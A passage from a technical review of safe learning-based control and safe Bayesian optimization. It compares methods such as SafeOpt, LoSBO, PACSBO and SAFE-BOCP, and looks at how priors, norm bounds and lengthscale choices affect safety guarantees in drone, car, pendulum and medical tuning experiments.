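Separating the two contributions takes three runs on the same machine, with the same safety limit:

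- the full method, with the prior and with learning;
- the same learner without the prior;
- a robust controller that has the prior, including the assumed limit on its error, but never updates its model.

If the robust controller does nearly as well as the full method, the learning added little, and the same is true of the prior if the learner without it does nearly as well. When both do badly, the full method's success depends on combining the prior with learning, so it makes no sense to assign each a percentage of the credit.

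A designer who removes the nominal model to measure how much the prior helps also has to raise the norm bound B or the kernel's amplitude, because the unknown function is now larger. Otherwise the learner becomes overconfident and the comparison exaggerates the value of the prior. The learner also still needs a safe seed to start.

The robust controller's performance depends on how large a model error the designer assumes. Assuming a needlessly large error makes the controller slow, which makes learning look more valuable than it is. The three runs should also be about equally safe, since a controller can gain speed by taking more risk.

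### What the published comparisons show

In simulations of a miniature car, Lahr and colleagues made a clean comparison between a controller that learns and one that does not. Training the GP recovered 3.7 of the 4.6 laps lost to caution, or about 80%. They did not test a learner without the nominal model, so their results do not measure how much the physics contributed.

Lew and colleagues removed only part of the prior. When they replaced the meta-learned features with generic ones, the success rate of their free-flying robot fell from 93.2% to 59.6% at low noise. Both versions kept the nominal model, so this drop measures only the value of the features. Rothfuss and colleagues also removed only part of the prior in their wafer-inspection experiments, where the plain GPs kept the kernels chosen from past data.

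Wang and colleagues came closest to the full test, because they compared their meta-learned safety filter with a GP filter without that prior and with a robust filter. Only the meta-learned filter got past three obstacles without further data, so the prior and the 20 measurements from the new task were both necessary. But the disturbance had one unknown number, so the result is weak evidence about larger machines.

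Some well-known experiments include neither comparison. Hewing and colleagues compared their learning race car with a nominal controller that had no safety margin and so was not robust. Vignola and colleagues and Wendl and colleagues ran separate experiments with real race cars, and in both the learner earned more reward than a safe initial policy, which is good evidence that learning helped. But Wendl and colleagues kept that policy as a fallback throughout, so we cannot tell from their experiment what the learner would have done without it.

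### Learning a drone's dynamics online

For each of its test systems, *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* includes a controller that does not learn. Its algorithm, SageDynX, makes two plans. The optimistic plan has the highest reward under any model that fits the data. The pessimistic plan has to be safe under all of these models, and the algorithm computes a lower bound on its reward. If the two rewards are close, more exploration could not improve the result much, so learning stops.

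Otherwise, SageDynX follows a safe plan to an uncertain state, takes a measurement there and replans immediately, without the machine having to return to its safe set first. Nobody has to reset the machine between trials.

The main experiments simulated a six-state drone that had to follow a heart-shaped path and a four-state car on an elliptical track. The score was cumulative regret, the accumulated distance from the path of a controller that knows the dynamics exactly. Over ten random seeds, SageDynX had about a tenth of the regret of a controller that used only the prior data. A second baseline, which explored first and then pursued the task, also did much worse than SageDynX. SageDynX violated no constraints on either system.

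This is strong evidence that learning improved on the prior, but the prior was substantial. The designers gave the drone's learner 21 features, so it only had to find their coefficients. It also started with measurements from a 256-point grid, with two values for each of the six states and two inputs. The grid spanned the whole allowed range, which included every orientation of the drone. If the two values were the ends of each range, some measurements were of a drone flying upside down at the edge of its permitted space. A simulator can produce such measurements without risk, but a real drone would have to collect them before safe learning began.

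The car's learner had nine features and 64 prior points, which the designers placed near its starting state. A smaller test on a pendulum used a GP with a squared exponential kernel and 27 prior points spread over the whole allowed range. The paper reports no run without the prior data, so the tenfold improvement measures what learning adds once the prior is in place.

The safety proof does not cover these runs either, because the experiments left out a safety margin that the theory requires. The margin depends on how many sampled models the planner checks each plan against. Instead of adding it, the experiments adjusted the number of models until the constraints held, using 15 for the drone and the car and 50 for the pendulum. The theorem on reward also assumes that the model is already accurate inside the initial safe set.

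### Why priors matter more on larger machines

The same paper proves a lower limit on the number of measurements that any algorithm needs to get within ε of the best reward. For a squared exponential kernel, the number of measurements n must grow at least as fast as

n ∼ (σ²/ε²) (ln(B/ε))^(n_x/2)

where σ is the noise level and n_x the number of states. The result is a worst case over all functions with norm at most B, and it applies when ε is small compared with B.

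Suppose a physical model reduces B/ε from 100 to 10. Then log(B/ε) halves, so the limit falls by a factor of 2^(n_x/2), which is 2 for a machine with two states, 8 for one with six and 64 for one with twelve. For a rougher Matérn kernel, the limit contains (B/ε)^(n_x/ν), where ν sets the smoothness. With ν = 2.5, the same physical model reduces the limit by a factor of about 6 with two states and about 250 with six.

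An equally good prior therefore saves proportionally more data on a larger machine. In a pendulum experiment, a learner can seem to depend little on its prior even if it would fail on a drone without one. Features are an even stronger prior because they remove the number of states from the exponent. This is why 21 unknown coefficients were enough for the six-state drone.

Brogat-Motte and colleagues tested learning without a model of the dynamics on a simulated vehicle that moves in a plane. Its control has only two parameters, both directions of acceleration. The learner tried 1,000 controls. In the strictest setting, which required a safety probability of 90%, the mean squared error of its predicted safety probabilities was 0.70 over 1,000 test predictions, compared with 0.002 when it could explore without limits. Since a probability lies between 0 and 1, an error of 0.70 suggests that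 the learner still had no useful prediction for most controls. It stayed cautious, but starting from a single known control, it had difficulty safely exploring even two parameters.

### Two landmark methods and their starting points

Two of the best-known methods for learning dynamics safely began with pendulums, and both rely on a prior model and an initial controller.

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network policy to balance a simulated inverted pendulum in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, and the pendulum never fell during learning. Their method uses a known model, which a designer can derive from physics, as the prior mean, and a GP learns that model's error. The designer can also derive the initial controller from the prior model, because most models are accurate near the operating point. This controller stabilises the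 machine only in a small region around its target. The learner then collects data inside the region it has certified and changes the policy to enlarge that region.

The earlier *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (2016) shows why the prior model is not enough on its own. In its pendulum experiment, a linear-quadratic regulator based on a linear approximation balances a 0.15 kg pendulum. The prior model has the wrong mass and friction, and without learning it certifies a region that includes states from which the pendulum would fall. The GP method starts from states within 5° of upright and moving at no more than 10° per second, and its estimate remains conservative. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the prior, since a robust controller would have allowed for errors in mass and friction. The GP intervals also used a fixed multiplier of 2.

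*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) combines a physical prior model with a backup controller that keeps the machine inside a known safe region once it is there. For a car, the backup could be a simple linear controller that holds it in the middle of its lane at low speed. Every plan has to lead back to the safe region despite the model's uncertainty. The paper tests the method on a simulated inverted pendulum. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2019) adds a cart-pole, which has four states.

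Both methods need an initial controller that is safe on the real machine before learning starts. If the designer derives that controller from the prior model, removing the model also means losing the safe starting point.

### A policy with 3,575 parameters

In *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems*, Wei, Yi and colleagues (2024) report safe tuning with up to several thousand parameters. Their algorithm, HdSafeBO, learned to rotate a bottle and hold it upright with a simulated arm and hand. The policy maps 65 observations to 55 muscles, which gives 3,575 parameters. The safety measure was the speed at which the bottle landed.

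The team reduced HdSafeBO's search space from 3,575 dimensions to 325. They recorded muscle activity during the task that the policy had to learn, then used principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns in data, to replace the 55 muscles with five groups that act together. None of the competing algorithms made progress in the original space, and some began to work only after the same reduction. HdSafeBO still outperformed them with 325 parameters, so the reduction does not explain all of its success.

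The algorithm also has a weaker safety requirement than SafeOpt. Each trial only has to be safe with probability at least α. If a GP predicts a safety value with mean μ and standard deviation s, and negative values are unsafe, then HdSafeBO accepts a trial when

μ + βs ≥ 0, where Φ(β) ≤ 1 − α

and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For α = 0.95, β is −1.64, so the mean has to be well above the limit. For α = 0.4, β can be 0.25, and the algorithm may accept a trial that it expects to be slightly unsafe. Wei and colleagues use this optimistic rule because cautious algorithms often cannot expand their safe set in high dimensions. They argue that in many applications a fair share of random trials is safe anyway.

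In a synthetic test with 1,000 parameters but only about 40 dimensions that mattered, 81% of HdSafeBO's samples were safe. The figure was 77% or 78% for the competing methods, including one that does not enforce safety while searching. SafeOpt could not expand from its starting points. HdSafeBO found better solutions than the others, but about one in five of its samples was unsafe, which would be unacceptable if an unsafe sample meant crashing a drone.

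Wei and colleagues also tuned spinal stimulation for a paraplegic patient, which involved setting 16 electrode contacts and a current. They converted each setting into an electric field map and trained a network on synthetic maps to compress each map to 16 numbers. Starting from 132 settings based on clinical knowledge, they ran 504 more trials over a month. Control improved for seven of eight muscles. Three settings (0.6%) were unsafe because they caused large leg movements, but none caused pain or injury. This is an impressive result on a person, but the search space had only 16 dimensions, and clinical knowledge had already restricted it.

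### What each learner had to find out

The table compares the main experiments. "Not modelled" means that the learner tuned settings without modelling the machine's motion.

| System | States | What the learner models | Prior supplied | Data from the target system | Earlier or simulated data | Does the proof cover the run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone gains, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2016 | not modelled | 2 gains, 1 score | safe gains, fixed kernel | 30 flights | none | no, constant multiplier |
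| Pendulum, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2017 | 2 | 3 inputs, 2 outputs | physical model, local controller, Lyapunov function | points in the certified region | none required | partly, practical variant of the algorithm |
| Water tanks, Tonini and colleagues | 3 | 3 inputs, 3 outputs | linear model and controller | 200 points, then online data | none | no, different multiplier |
| Race car, Hewing and colleagues | 6 | 5 inputs, 3 outputs | equations of motion | 325 points | none | no, approximate uncertainty |
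| Race car, Lahr and colleagues | 9 | 5 inputs, 3 outputs | equations of motion | 400 points | none | no, approximate uncertainty |
| Quadrotor, Torrente and colleagues | 13 | 3 functions of 1 input | rigid-body model | 20 points per function | simulated flights in some runs | no safety proof |
| Quadrotor, Capone and colleagues | 10 | one GP per state derivative | barrier function, part of the model | up to 100,000 measurements a second | 10 points | only if it sampled fast enough |
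| Free-flyer, Lew and colleagues | 6 | 32 coefficients for each of 6 outputs | nominal model, learned features | usually 2 or 3 exploratory movements | simulated payloads | no, finite sampling |
| Wafer stage, Rothfuss and colleagues | not modelled | 3 gains, 2 scores | learned mean and kernel | about 40 trials | 8,000 measurements | no safety proof |
| Race car avoiding tyres (SBSRL), Vignola and colleagues | 7 | 45 inputs, next state | safe policy, recordings | 75 episodes | 25,000 transitions from the same car | no, neural ensemble |
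| Drone, *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* | 6 | 21 coefficients | features, safe set | one measurement every second step | 256 points | no, margin left out |
| Spinal stimulation, Wei and colleagues | not modelled | 16 inputs, 2 scores | clinical settings, compressed inputs | 504 trials | 132 settings, synthetic maps | no, assumptions only approximate |
| Planar vehicle, Brogat-Motte and colleagues | 4 | 2 control parameters and time | one safe control, smoothness | 1,000 controls | none | no, heuristic multipliers |

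The number of states is a poor guide to how much a learner had to learn. The 13-state quadrotor, for example, has the simplest learned functions in the table. Only two experiments use a GP with a general-purpose kernel and more than five inputs. One is the quadrotor of Capone and colleagues, which needed an extreme sampling rate, and the other is the spinal stimulation trial, which tolerated some unsafe settings.

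No experiment has an unqualified yes in the last column. A run without violations is still evidence of safety, but the theorem adds little to that evidence if the run did not meet the theorem's conditions.

### How much credit learning deserves

A sceptic can point out that the part a GP has to learn stays small even as the machines get larger. Engineers choose the few inputs that matter, and a physical model or an earlier controller supplies the safe seed. On this view, the safe exploration of a 13-state drone is mostly due to rigid-body mechanics, and the number of states would mislead someone who wanted to use the same algorithm on a machine without a good model.

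Using known physics is good engineering, because nobody has to learn Newton's laws from crashes, and a method that needs only 20 measurements as a result is better than one that needs 20,000. Learning still helps, because a robust controller with a fixed worst-case bound has to allow for every payload or level of grip for as long as it runs, whereas a learner can rule most of them out after a few measurements. Lahr's car got faster for this reason, and the certified set in one of Tonini's simulations grew by 28%. In *Safe Interactive Model-Based Learning* (2019), the safe set of a simulated pendulum also grew when the model became less uncertain, although its prediction accuracy stayed about the same.

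The most relevant comparison depends on whether a good model of the machine already exists. If a company has such a model of its drone, the comparison with a robust controller matters most, and the evidence that learning helps is fairly good. For a new kind of machine without such a model, the comparison with a learner that has no prior matters more. Those results are much less encouraging and come mostly from small systems.

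### A small residual does not make safety easy to check

A good prior reduces the number of measurements the learner needs. But even with a perfect model, proving that the controller keeps the machine safe when it starts from any state in some region still requires work. Someone has to find a Lyapunov function or an invariant set, which is a region the machine never leaves, and check it over the full state.

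Berkenkamp and colleagues do this in the 2017 pendulum study by dividing the state space into a grid. At each grid point x, with u the policy's action there, they check that the Lyapunov function V will fall:

V(μ(x, u)) + L_V β σ(x, u) < V(x) − Lτ

Here μ is the predicted next state, L_V limits how steeply V can change, and βσ is the model's margin of error. The term Lτ accounts for the states between grid points. L limits how quickly the change in V can vary from one state to another, and τ is the largest distance from any state to its nearest grid point, measured as the sum of the distances along each axis.

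If m is the predicted fall in V, then the condition allows a grid distance of at most

τ < (m − L_V β σ)/L

Learning can reduce σ to zero, but τ must still be below m/L. So even a perfect model needs a fine grid.

Suppose 100 points per axis are enough for a machine with two state variables, which makes 10,000 points. With six, the distances along the axes add up, so the same τ takes 300 points per axis, or 729 trillion points. If model error took up half of m, a perfect model would allow twice the distance and shrink the grid by a factor of 64, but that still leaves about 11 trillion points. The learner also has to repeat the check whenever the model or the policy changes.

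Physics can also help with verification. The energy of a mechanical system is often a good candidate for V, and the port-Hamiltonian structure guarantees an energy balance for all states, so the balance doesn't have to be checked on a grid. But the candidate still has to work for the actual controller, with its limits on force and torque.

Random sampling takes less computation than a grid. *Safe Interactive Model-Based Learning* verified its pendulum sets with 5,000 sampled states. If 5,000 random states all pass, then with 95% confidence at most 0.06% of the region fails, regardless of the number of dimensions. A square containing 0.06% of a two-dimensional region spans 2.4% of the range along each axis, while a cube containing the same share of a six-dimensional region spans 29%. The same test can therefore miss a much wider unsafe region in a system with more dimensions, and a controller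 might steer the system into it.

Koller and colleagues avoid checking the whole state space by following one plan at a time. They enclose all the states the machine might reach at each step in an ellipsoid. Describing the shape of an ellipsoid takes 21 numbers for six states and 91 for thirteen, which is easy for a computer. If the current ellipsoid has radius l, then the margin they add for the next step is

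βσ + ½L_h l² + L_g l

L_g limits how quickly the residual can change, so a small residual shrinks the first and last terms. The middle term comes from the curvature of the known physical model and remains even if there is nothing left to learn. The margins form a box, and the ellipsoid around that box has to be √n_x times as wide along each axis, about 2.4 times for six states. This extra width can build up over a long plan until no plan looks safe.

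The plan must also end in a region already known to be safe, and Koller and colleagues acknowledge that such a region is difficult to find for general systems. For the drone in the SageDynX experiments, the designers used an ellipsoid around states with zero velocity, because a drone can hover. A walking robot in mid-stride has no such resting state nearby, even if its motion is modeled accurately.

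## When the assumed size or smoothness is wrong

A certificate can pass every check over the full state and still fail on the real machine if the GP's intervals are too narrow. Their width depends on the size and smoothness that the designer assumed for the unknown function before the first trial.

Suppose a learner tunes one setting x, and f(x) is the safety margin, which must not fall below zero. A noise-free trial at x = 0 gives a margin of 1. The GP has a prior mean of zero and a squared exponential kernel with amplitude 1 and lengthscale l. At a distance s from the trial, the correlation with the measured value is ρ = exp(−s²/2l²), so the posterior mean is ρ and the standard deviation is √(1 − ρ²). The learner certifies a setting if ρ ≥ β√(1 − ρ²), which works out as

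s ≤ l √(ln(1 + 1/β²))

With β = 2, it certifies every setting within 0.47 lengthscales of the trial.

Suppose the true margin is 1 − (x/0.4)², so the safe settings run from −0.4 to 0.4. With a lengthscale of 0.5, the learner certifies settings up to 0.24, where the margin is still 0.65. With a lengthscale of 1, it certifies settings up to 0.47, where the margin is −0.39. SafeOpt tends to choose uncertain settings at the edge of the safe set, so its first trial after the seed could break the limit. A single measurement is equally probable under both lengthscales, so the seed measurement could not have shown that the longer one was unsafe.

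An amplitude that is too small has a similar effect. With a lengthscale of 0.5, halving the amplitude extends the certified range from 0.24 to 0.42, slightly past the limit.

In principle, a larger norm bound B can make up for a long lengthscale. Without noise, the proven multiplier β equals B. Any function that equals 1 at zero and 0 at ±0.4 has a norm of at least 2.4 under the shorter lengthscale and at least 8.9 under the longer one. So β = 2 was too small in both cases, and the learner with the shorter lengthscale stayed safe only because this particular function left some margin for error. Because a function's norm depends on the kernel, the designer can choose a meaningful B only after fixing the kernel.

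### What happens with a fixed multiplier

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, examined how researchers run SafeOpt and its variants. As far as they could tell, every implementation had replaced the β from the safety proofs with a rule of thumb, such as a constant of 2, 3 or 4.

To see how much this matters, they generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 under a squared exponential kernel. They drew 10,000 noisy data sets from each function and computed the GP's intervals with the correct kernel and β = 2. On average, the true function went outside the intervals somewhere for 27% of the data sets, though the rate varied greatly between functions. The proven multiplier would have been above 10, because B is one of its terms.

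Leaving an interval does not always lead to an unsafe trial, so they also ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on each function, with 20 trials per run. The last column shows how far the learner got from the safety limit towards the best possible value.

| Multiplier | Did not start | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 2 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
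| Computed with B = 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| Computed with B = 10, the true norm | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Computed with B = 20 | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |

The average of 0.9% for B = 2.5 is below the allowed failure probability δ of 1%, but the theorem's 1% limit applies to each function separately, and the worst function had violations in 13.4% of runs. An engineer tuning one machine cannot know in advance whether its function is one with frequent violations.

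### Why a very large B is no cure

With the norm bound B set to the true norm, SafeOpt had no violations in a million runs, but it never got started in almost a third of them. Doubling B raised that share to two thirds.

The formula for the certified distance shows why. For a large β and a margin of 1, the distance is close to l/β, which is 0.05 lengthscales for β = 20 and 0.01 for β = 100. SafeOpt chooses from a grid of settings, so if the nearest grid point is further away than this, the safe set never grows. Repeating the trial at the seed reduces the effect of noise but cannot extend the distance, because the formula already assumes a noiseless measurement. The version that Fiedler and colleagues ran uses a known limit on the function's slope to enlarge the safe set, but it also starts from the lower end of the GP's interval, so a very wide interval stops it too.

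### Why engineers cannot work out B

Fiedler and colleagues compute the square root in the multiplier from the inputs the learner has tried, so they need neither the worst-case information gain nor heuristics for this part. They found no comparable way to get B.

Engineers often know the largest value a score can reach or how quickly it can change, but the norm also depends on much finer detail. One formula for the norm is a weighted sum over the waves that make up the function. For a squared exponential kernel, a wave of wavelength λ contributes about exp(π²l²/λ²) times as much to the norm as a very slow wave of the same height. At a wavelength of one lengthscale, this factor is about 19,000, so a ripple with a height of 0.001 counts as much as a slow wave with a height of 19. Nobody would notice such a ripple in a controller's score or be able to rule it out. Other formulas use function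 values at finitely many points, but they generally give only lower bounds on the norm, and a safe learner needs an upper bound.

For the same reason, an engineer can't just choose a cautious value, because it is unclear which values are cautious.

A correct norm does not help if the lengthscale is wrong. In another experiment, Fiedler and colleagues gave SafeOpt the true norm but a lengthscale four times too long. They report that it broke the limit in 12.57% of all runs, but in only 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) for the worst function. The worst function cannot have a lower rate than the average, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. With the correct lengthscale, using a squared exponential kernel for functions from a rougher Matérn kernel barely affected performance. The team suspects that the lengthscale matters more than the type of kernel.

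Engineers with records of similar tasks can first use those records to calibrate the kernel, as SaMBO does. Without such records, they need a method that relies on a different assumption.

### Basing safety on a slope limit

Fiedler and colleagues propose an algorithm called LoSBO (Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization), which does not use the GP to decide what is safe. The user supplies a Lipschitz constant L, the steepest slope the function can have, and a limit E on the size of the measurement noise. After a trial at x_t with the result y, LoSBO certifies every setting x for which

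y − E − L |x − x_t| ≥ h

where h is the safety limit. The proof takes two steps. The true value at x_t is at least y − E, and moving from x_t to x can lower it by at most L |x − x_t|. If L and E are correct, every trial is safe with certainty, not just with high probability. The GP only helps choose which certified setting to try next, so the user can change β or refit the kernel at any time without affecting safety.

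In the opening example, the slope is at most 6.25 between −0.5 and 0.5. With L = 6.25, LoSBO certifies settings up to 0.16 after the first trial. If the learner always tries the right-hand edge next, the certified range grows to 0.29, then 0.37, and approaches 0.4 without passing it. With L = 2, LoSBO would certify settings up to 0.5 after the first trial, even though the margin there is −0.56. LoSBO therefore fails in the same way as SafeOpt if its assumption is wrong.

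On the 100 random functions, LoSBO had no violations, failed to start in 0.02% of runs and reached a final performance of 90.9%, better than every version of SafeOpt in the table. However, the team calculated L from the true function and added 10%. The experiment therefore shows how LoSBO performs when the user knows L almost exactly. For real use, Fiedler and colleagues suggest deriving L from physics or a detailed simulation. Estimating it from trials on the machine would not work, because those trials would already have to be safe.

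A single slope limit must cover the steepest part of the function, which can make exploration very slow elsewhere. For the one-state controller whose cost rises from 10 at a gain of 0.05 to 50 at 0.01, the slope at 0.01 is about 5,000. If the limit on the cost were 10, a trial at a gain of 0.6, where the cost is 1.6, would certify only gains within 0.002 of 0.6, although gains down to 0.05 are safe. The engineer could exclude the smallest gains to allow a lower slope limit, but would need to know roughly where the steep part begins.

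LoSBO also generalises less far from its data than a physics-based kernel. With the right features, data from small swings of a pendulum can be enough to certify that large swings are safe, whereas a slope limit certifies only a ball around each trial. The balls are simple enough that a variant called LoS-GP-UCB searches each one directly with an optimiser instead of using a grid, which makes the method usable with more settings.

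LoSBO is not guaranteed to find good settings. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it fails to explore properly in some unusual cases, although they saw none in their experiments. The noise must also be bounded, which Gaussian noise is not. In the experiments, the team used bounded noise and set E to twice the bound. This prevents a safe trial near the safety threshold from producing a reading below it and triggering an emergency stop.

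### Estimating the norm from data

Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), in *PACSBO*, note that the slope and noise limits are usually unknown too. They keep SafeOpt's intervals and estimate B while the learner runs.

The norm of the GP mean usually underestimates the true norm. In the opening example it is 1 after the first trial, although the true norm is at least 2.4 or 8.9, depending on the lengthscale. PACSBO therefore trains a neural network on artificial functions with known norms to predict the true norm from the norm of the GP mean and how densely the data cover the range.

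As a second check, the algorithm generates thousands of random functions that fit the measurements so far. It accepts the network's estimate if the estimate exceeds the average norm of these functions by a statistical margin. If the estimate still fails with the maximum number of functions, the algorithm multiplies it by a safety factor. In one example with a true norm of 1, an estimate had to reach 5.7 to pass after five measurements, 3.0 after 20 and 1.7 after 50.

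By the theorem, an estimate that passes the check is probably high enough if the random functions' norms are, on average, at least as large as the true function's. Their norms depend on the user's settings. Each random function is a sum of 100 kernel functions with random coefficients. Before any data is collected, a typical norm is about 5.8 if the coefficients lie between −1 and 1, and about 0.23 if they lie between −0.04 and 0.04.

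The team tried the smaller range on a function with a norm of 2, so the theorem's assumption was probably false. PACSBO stayed safe, while SafeOpt with B = 0.4 ran unsafe trials. PACSBO's safety was probably due to the neural network, but the network's predictions have no guarantee. PACSBO also tuned two gains on a real rotary pendulum without a failure in 15 trials. The paper proves a result about the norm estimate and leaves a safety proof for the whole algorithm to future work.

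*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives that proof for an improved version. This version generates 1,000 random functions that fit the data and sets B to a value near the top of their norms instead of the average. With the paper's settings, B has to exceed the norms of about 92% of the functions. The proof assumes that the true function's norm is like one more draw from the same distribution. Under that assumption, the whole run is safe with probability at least 89%, and this statement itself holds with 99% confidence. SafeOpt with a correct B and the same δ would guarantee 99%, so not knowing B weakens the guarantee considerably.

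In a test on 200 functions with norms between 1 and 10, the estimate was too low for only two. This is encouraging, but the test's settings made low estimates less likely. A random function with 500 coefficients between −1 and 1 typically has a norm of about 13 before any data are used, which is higher than any of the true norms. The measurements were also spread evenly over the whole range, while a safe learner's data cluster around its seed.

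Both versions handle this clustering by also estimating separate norms for small regions around the data. Functions are often smoother in these regions than in unsafe ones, where a slight change in a gain can make a machine unstable. A smaller local norm gives narrower intervals and faster exploration. The 2025 version also gives each small region its own grid, which helps when there are many settings.

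Tokmak and colleagues compared this version with SafeOpt on six simulated control tasks with one to eight parameters. They trained a policy for each task, then changed the environment, for example by adding wind, and let the learner correct the policy's actions. Their method improved the reward in all six tasks without a violation. SafeOpt often broke the limit when B was small, and mostly explored little or stopped early when B was large. Their method also tuned two gains on a real rotary pendulum in 30 iterations, all safe.

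### Covering a range of lengthscales

PACSBO and its successor still need the right kernel. If the lengthscale is unknown, a designer can use intervals that hold for every plausible value, as Capone, Lederer and Hirche proposed in 2022. Their method uses the data to find a region of plausible kernel parameters and widens the interval to cover all of them.

In the opening example, a learner that allowed for every lengthscale between 0.5 and 1 would certify settings only up to 0.24, which is safe. If it also allowed for lengthscales down to 0.05, it would certify settings only up to 0.024. More data can rule out some lengthscales and widen the safe set, but the first measurement does not favour any of them, so the initial range has to come from a prior.

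In 2019, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause instead proposed an algorithm that gradually shortens the lengthscale and raises the norm bound, so that the model eventually covers the true function. Tokmak and colleagues point out that the method was not designed for safety and does not guarantee when this will happen. Until it does, the learner can make the mistake in the opening example.

### Accepting some violations

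*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) makes no assumption about the safety function. Its algorithm, SAFE-BOCP, guarantees that at most a chosen share α of the trials is unsafe by adjusting β according to how often the learner has already broken the limit.

The algorithm keeps a score e. After every trial it adds η(1 − α′) to the score if the trial was unsafe and subtracts ηα′ if it was safe. Here η sets the speed of adjustment and α′ is slightly smaller than α. The next multiplier is

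β = Φ⁻¹((1 + e)/2)

where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function. Scores below 0 count as 0, and scores above 1 count as 1. At a score of 1 the multiplier is infinite, and the learner may only repeat the safe seed.

For example, if a user allows four violations in 40 trials, with η = 2 and a starting score of 0, then α′ is 0.064. If the first trial is unsafe, the score jumps to 1.87 and the learner must repeat the seed seven times before the score drops below 1. It then continues with a multiplier of about 2.2. The proof works by counting how often such jumps can occur, so it holds for any function and any kernel. A bad kernel can make the search less efficient, but it can't raise the violation rate above α.

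At a score of 0, however, the multiplier is 0, and the learner uses the GP's mean without any safety margin. In the opening example the mean is positive everywhere, so the learner would treat every setting as safe. The algorithm drops its margin whenever it is far enough within its budget, so it is likely to commit some of the violations the user allows. Starting with a higher score makes the first trials more cautious.

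The user still has to supply a seed that stays safe however often the learner repeats it. The algorithm also needs feedback after every trial on whether that trial was safe. If this feedback is noisy, the user needs to know how often large errors occur, and the algorithm also counts readings slightly above the limit as violations. With 25 trials, Gaussian noise and 90% confidence, any reading less than about 2.6 standard deviations above the limit counts as a violation.

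Zhang and colleagues compared SAFE-BOCP with SafeOpt on a synthetic function, using a lengthscale three times too long. They gave SafeOpt the norm that would have been correct with the right lengthscale. SafeOpt's cumulative share of unsafe trials was above 30% for much of the 50-trial run. SAFE-BOCP stayed below its target of 30% throughout and found a slightly better solution. When the kernel and B were both correct, SafeOpt had no violations.

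*Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, da Silva and Jensen, 2026) extends the method to limits that nobody can measure directly. For example, a new treatment might have to be nearly as good as the standard one, but nobody can observe how the standard one would have worked for a patient who got the new one. The algorithm uses earlier patients to estimate an upper limit on that missing outcome. This estimate may be wrong with probability ε, so to keep the overall violation rate within α, the learner has to aim for a lower rate, (α − ε)/(1 − ε). With α = 5% and ε = 1%, that is about 4%. With four such estimates, it would be about 1%.

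This again assumes that the earlier patients are comparable to the new ones, or that the user knows how to reweight them. In tests on a chemical reaction simulator and a set of film ratings, the method kept violations below the target, but it often fell back on the standard choice when the tolerance was small. Avery and colleagues warn that controlling the violation rate is not enough for most high-risk uses, including medicine. A blood pressure reading just over the limit adds as much to the rate as a death.

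### What the user still has to know

All of these methods need a safe seed. The table shows what else they require.

| Method | What the user has to know | What the method guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt with the proven β | kernel, norm bound B, noise level | no violations, with probability 1 − δ |
| LoSBO | slope limit L, noise limit E | no violations |
| Norm estimate, Tokmak and colleagues, 2025 | kernel, noise level, a way to generate functions like the true one | no violations, with a lower probability than SafeOpt |
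| Intervals for unknown kernel parameters | type of kernel, prior over its parameters | intervals that contain the true function with high probability |
| SAFE-BOCP | whether each trial was safe, or how large the noise can be | a limited share of violations |
| Extension by Avery and colleagues | comparable data from the standard choice | a limited share of violations |

All of these methods still need a prior if no trial may be unsafe. The learner can approve an untried setting only if the designer has already ruled out every function that fits the data but is unsafe there. The designer does so by assuming a value for B or L, or by choosing the random functions in the norm estimate. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption imposes a prior on f.

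SAFE-BOCP does not rule out any functions, so it must be allowed to make mistakes. Its proof requires a positive α′, which means the user must allow more than one violation per run.

When a single bad trial does damage, the slope limit L is usually the easiest assumption to defend, because it has physical units and an engineer can compare it with a simulation or the known limits of the machine. A norm bound or a distribution over random functions can't be checked as directly. LoSBO will still be slow wherever the function is much flatter than L allows, and an engineer who lowers L to speed it up takes the same risk as one who lengthens the lengthscale.

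## When the physics or the task family is wrong

A norm bound or a slope limit restricts how much a function can change when its inputs change. Neither protects against changes in the machine's behaviour that occur while the model's inputs stay the same. This happens when the designer leaves something that affects the machine, such as the surface it drives on, out of the model's inputs.

### A dry track and a wet one

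In an invented example, a car has to stop in front of an obstacle. The nominal model predicts that the car slows at exactly the commanded rate u, and a GP learns the residual as a function of speed and u. On a dry track, a command of 7 m/s² slows the car at 6.8 m/s², so the residual is −0.2. On a wet track, the tyres cannot slow the car at more than 4.9 m/s², so the residual at the same speed and command is −2.1. Commands below about 5 m/s² have the same effect on both surfaces.

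The GP has an amplitude of 1, a noise level of 0.2 and a multiplier of 3. After 100 dry measurements at this speed and command, its standard deviation is 0.02, and its interval for the deceleration runs from 6.74 to 6.86. The interval is just as narrow on the wet track, because its width depends only on which inputs the learner has tried, and it has already tried this speed and command.

| Model | Lowest deceleration it allows for | Distance at which braking starts, from 20 m/s | Result on the wet track |
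|---|---|---|---|
| GP on speed and command | 6.74 m/s² | 29.7 m | hits the obstacle at about 10 m/s |
| GP with grip as a third input | 4.00 m/s² | 50.0 m | stops 9 m early |
| Exact knowledge of the wet track | 4.90 m/s² | 40.8 m | stops at the obstacle |

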